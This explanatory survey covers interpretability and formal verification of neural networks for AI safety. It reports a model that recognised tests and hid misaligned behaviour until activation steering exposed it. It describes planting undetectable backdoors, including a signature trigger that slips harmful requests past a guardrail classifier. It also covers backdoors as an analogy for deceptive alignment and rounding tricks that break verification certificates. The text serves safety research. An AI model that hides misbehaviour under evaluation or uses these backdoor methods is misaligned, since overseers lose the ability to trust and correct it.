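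Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer treats complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the approximation error of feature dictionaries shows no sign of disappearing, and that models often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The team now judges methods by whether they help with concrete tasks.

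Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behavior, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers took the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

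Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. Shi and colleagues likewise found that detectors built from dictionaries did worse on average than ordinary probes. Nanda thinks the hope of proving that a model contains no deception is too narrow a justification for interpretability. In the introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would still help, if other techniques fill the gaps.

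The two sides agree on much of the evidence, and Google DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop. Their disagreement matters most for dangers that nobody can name in advance. Researchers can name invariance and refusal in one domain, so they can write a specification or collect examples and make a targeted claim. A list of all the model's other features would do little to fix any weaknesses in that claim.

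Nobody can specify a danger they haven't thought of, or collect examples of it to train a probe. A partial dictionary of features can still uncover such a danger, and researchers have used one to find a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. But finding nothing would rule out such a danger only if the dictionary were close to complete. If it contained 90 percent of the features, a dangerous feature picked at random would have a 10 percent chance of being missing, and the chance is probably higher for a rare one.

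## Conditions under which a guarantee stops holding

A certificate can be valid while the system that relies on it is unsafe. The proof covers a function with fixed weights over a stated set of inputs. The deployed network may behave differently on inputs outside that set, rounding may make its outputs differ from those of the function, and its developer may have updated it since the proof. The network is also usually one part of a larger system, and the proof does not cover the other parts.

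### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves loans. The company can deliver a network that passes all the bank's tests but contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can then change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, and get it approved.

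The first construction uses a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker, which treats one part of each input to the network as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's answer. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the network behaves as before on nearly all of them.

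This construction works for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Without the key, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially can find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the checker.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so that the weights contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to any input then flips the network's answer. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving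 a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

Language models have many trained layers, so the second construction doesn't cover them. The first could in principle apply to a guardrail classifier, since a prompt can be long enough to hold a signature. Someone with the key could then get a harmful request past the classifier by adding the right string of characters.

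Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but every gradient is zero, whatever the training objective. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights.

### What the backdoor theorems leave open

A sound verifier won't give a false proof even if the network has a backdoor. If the perturbation set around an input contains a version of that input that flips the answer, the verifier can't prove that the answer stays the same across the set. If the set is too small to contain such a version, the proof is correct but doesn't cover the backdoor.

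The second construction limits what a fast verifier can achieve. A sound verifier can never prove invariance for the backdoored networks over a perturbation set that includes the backdoor's changes, because the property is false for them. If a sound and efficient verifier could often prove it for honestly trained networks of this type, its results would distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out. Any sound and efficient verifier must therefore also fail to prove invariance for almost all the honest networks.

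A complete verifier can avoid this limit by taking exponential time, and a developer can avoid it by training the network differently. The theorem also doesn't apply to smaller perturbation sets. It therefore doesn't contradict any of the proofs in the earlier sections, but it shows that some true properties have no efficient verifier.

Randomized smoothing can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging a network's answers over random noise removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

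### Detecting a trigger as it arrives

A defender may have an easier task if they only need to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
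3. The attacker builds a second function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

With unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension d of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The best possible defender loses with probability roughly proportional to dε, capped at one half, the probability of losing by guessing. Defense is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

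Rarer backdoors are easier to catch. The defender can evaluate the function they received on random inputs, use the results to predict the output on the suspicious input, and compare that prediction with the function's actual output. If the backdoor is rare enough, it is unlikely to affect the random inputs, so the prediction usually matches the output of f, the function without the backdoor.

A defender with limited computation can still win for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that there is a cryptographic way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient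 defense works for every network.

For some classes, looking at the mechanism is faster than learning. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints and the input bits are random. At most about one input in a million will need 30 or more checks, because at most one input in 2^30 reaches each endpoint that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at an endpoint reached only after many checks, so the defender can flag any input that needs too many.

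This defense requires only one run of the tree and no understanding of what it is for. But it doesn't extend easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. Each gate in the formula still receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so looking for rare patterns at single gates would not reveal the backdoor.

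ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would behave cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because defense in the backdoor game relies on the trigger being random, and nothing would make it random in deceptive alignment. Developers would also have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they can examine the whole training process.

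### Proofs over real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^24 has no effect. As a result, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both.

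*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first systematic search for counterexamples to verified networks. Jia and Rinard darkened images until a complete verifier could barely prove invariance, then looked for tiny changes that would change the real network's classification. They tested 64 images on each of five standard ways of computing the same network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Successes ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64, depending on how the software carried out the same multiplications.

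These images were deliberately borderline. CROWN computes looser bounds, so it couldn't prove invariance for any of the darkened digits and gave no false proofs here. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether looseness is enough protection in practice. The certifier bounds how much a network's outputs can change per unit of distance between inputs, and it has a machine-checked proof of correctness for exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual perturbation sizes. The only false certificates came from specially constructed images and perturbations of at most about two millionths.

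An attacker who controls the weights can be much more effective. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a real computer the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. The same attack refuted 7.9 percent of the certificates for a classifier of small photographs.

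Rounding can also trigger a backdoor. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 into a digit classifier, whose result switched a backdoor on or off. One version classified 98.11 percent of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another depended on the order of additions. In one setup on a graphics processor, it classified 0.11 percent correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at a time.

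Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks, and every configuration failed on at least two of the attacks. These verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they aim to bound the network as computed in exact arithmetic, which is a different function from the deployed network, where results are rounded. Language model services often process several requests together, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. A proof about a deployed model would have to cover every order that this can produce.

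Murray's own certifier, one of several ways to close the gap, calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set and requires the correct answer to lead by that much more. It rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, lost few valid certificates on most of the models, and took only milliseconds per input. The theory behind it is machine-checked, but the program that applies it is not.

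Another option is to restrict a network to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that the verifier can compute exactly what the deployed network computes. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that verifying such networks against standard linear specifications is in NP, as it is with exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead studies whether general software verification tools can verify a network's actual code.

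### How the contest now checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge which verifier is right when two give contradictory answers. Earlier editions of the annual contest accepted a counterexample even if it violated the specification's limits, provided the violation was within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct.

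A verifier can prove that the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But if the rules let x1 reach 1.0001, another tool can submit the point (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002, as a counterexample. That point refutes a slightly different property from the one the verifier proved.

In 2026, the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they reran the network on that input. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could show that another tool's proof was wrong. If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample didn't count against any other tool's proof.

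The new rule makes judging reproducible, but it doesn't settle every case because the reference software also rounds. A point very close to the boundary might be a counterexample in that software but not in exact arithmetic, or the reverse.

### Certificates after a model changes

A proof about a fixed network doesn't automatically apply after fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) or pruning (removing some weights). For example, the guarantee for the small network with outputs A and B failed when one weight changed from 1 to −3.

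A developer can verify the updated network from scratch, but much of the old proof may still be useful. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the tree of cases from a branch-and-bound proof, remove splits that helped little, and start verifying the updated network from the remaining cases. In their worked example, the original proof required nine bound calculations. Starting from its final cases reduced this to five, and removing the unhelpful splits reduced it to three.

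The method was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The result is a full proof for the new network, because the verifier recalculates every bound and reuses only the choice of splits. Reusing the old splits therefore can't make the verifier certify a property that the update has made false.

How much of a proof can be reused depends on how the network was changed. *MUC-G4* (2025) reports that the contradictions used to rule out cases in the original proof often still hold after quantization, which mostly leaves the same units on and off. Pruning changes the on/off pattern more, so the search takes longer.

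Reuse also helps when answering several questions about one unchanged network, though the savings are modest. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from storing impossible combinations of unit states. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) automates choosing which intermediate results to share, and gains an average of 13 percent over earlier sharing methods in favorable cases.

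Another option is to prove the property for many possible weights in advance. In the small network, A − B is at least 0.2 throughout the square. If each of the two output biases can change by up to 0.05, the difference can fall by at most 0.1, so the answer is still A everywhere in the square. Any update within those limits needs no new proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) does this by giving every weight a range. Wider ranges allow larger updates but make the bounds looser.

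Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest ranges of weight values that keep a network's accuracy on an existing task above a chosen level. They use interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs for all weights within those ranges. After any later training, they move each weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value, so the guarantee holds whatever data or training method was used.

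The bounds become looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. For an 18-layer photo classifier, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the whole network on the first task but updated only the last layer afterward. They also tested hate-speech classifiers that take a language model's representation of a text as input, which is closer to the refusal example. But their guarantee concerns average accuracy on a distribution of texts, so an update could stay within the permitted ranges and still change the answer to a particular harmful request.

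Fine-tuning can quickly weaken a language model's safeguards, including refusal, even when the user has no harmful intent. Someone who publishes a model might want proof that others have changed it only within agreed limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to prove this cryptographically without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, a proof took about six minutes to create, occupied 1.7 megabytes and took about 10 milliseconds to check. Such a proof limits how the weights change. It also limits how the model's behavior changes only if there is a known bound on the model's sensitivity to its weights, and the resulting limit on behavior can be very loose.

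### A verified component in an unverified system

A proof about a component must be combined with other facts to show that the system is safe. For example, a guarantee that an aircraft network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain encounter helps only if the sensors report the encounter correctly and the pilot can follow the advice in time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to make these other facts part of the guarantee. A system of this kind has three components:

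- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that a powerful AI system should write a program for the task, along with a proof that the program meets the safety requirements. A small, trusted checker then allows the program to run only if the proof is valid. Checking each step of a proof is simple, even though finding the proof may be extremely hard. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the large network works or whether it has a backdoor, as long as all the network's actions have to pass the checker.

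Suppose an AI system writes the software for a drug pump, and the specification limits the dose to 5 milliliters an hour. The program could return the smaller of the calculated dose and 5 as its last step, which makes the property easy to prove. But the proof doesn't show that 5 milliliters an hour is safe. That depends on the drug's concentration, the patient's weight and any other medicines, none of which appear in the program.

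Critics such as Andrew Dickson consider modeling the world accurately the hard part. A proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it, and no one has a model of a human body or a society accurate enough to prove that an action will do no harm. Better methods for finding proofs wouldn't supply the measurements needed to build one. Critics also argue that a developer who demanded proofs for every potentially dangerous use would fall far behind less careful competitors.

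Supporters reply that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter for the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes this position and recommends overestimating those effects where possible. For the pump, the model could assume the most sensitive plausible patient and the strongest available concentration. The guarantee would then also hold for less sensitive patients, but the permitted dose might be too small to help many of them. Supporters also expect AI systems to become much better at writing proofs, which would reduce the effort required.

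The proposal looks most promising where the specification is already mathematical, such as a requirement that software never write outside its own memory. It helps much less with refusal, which has no formal definition and would also require a model of what a reader could do with each reply. If a learned classifier were used in place of the definition or the model, it would need its own guarantee.

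### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators already have to decide what evidence is enough for a component that nobody fully understands. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks that assist people or work alongside them. It doesn't require an explanation of every weight, and formal proof is one possible source of evidence about robustness under it.

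Under the guidance, developers instead have to define the network's operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. They have to test the trained network on independent data and examine how stable its outputs are when inputs change. After converting the network for the aircraft's hardware and software, they have to verify it again, which addresses some of the differences that rounding and quantization can cause.

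The guidance also assumes that the network stays fixed after approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and systems that continue to learn in service, because evidence about a fixed network may not apply to one that keeps changing.
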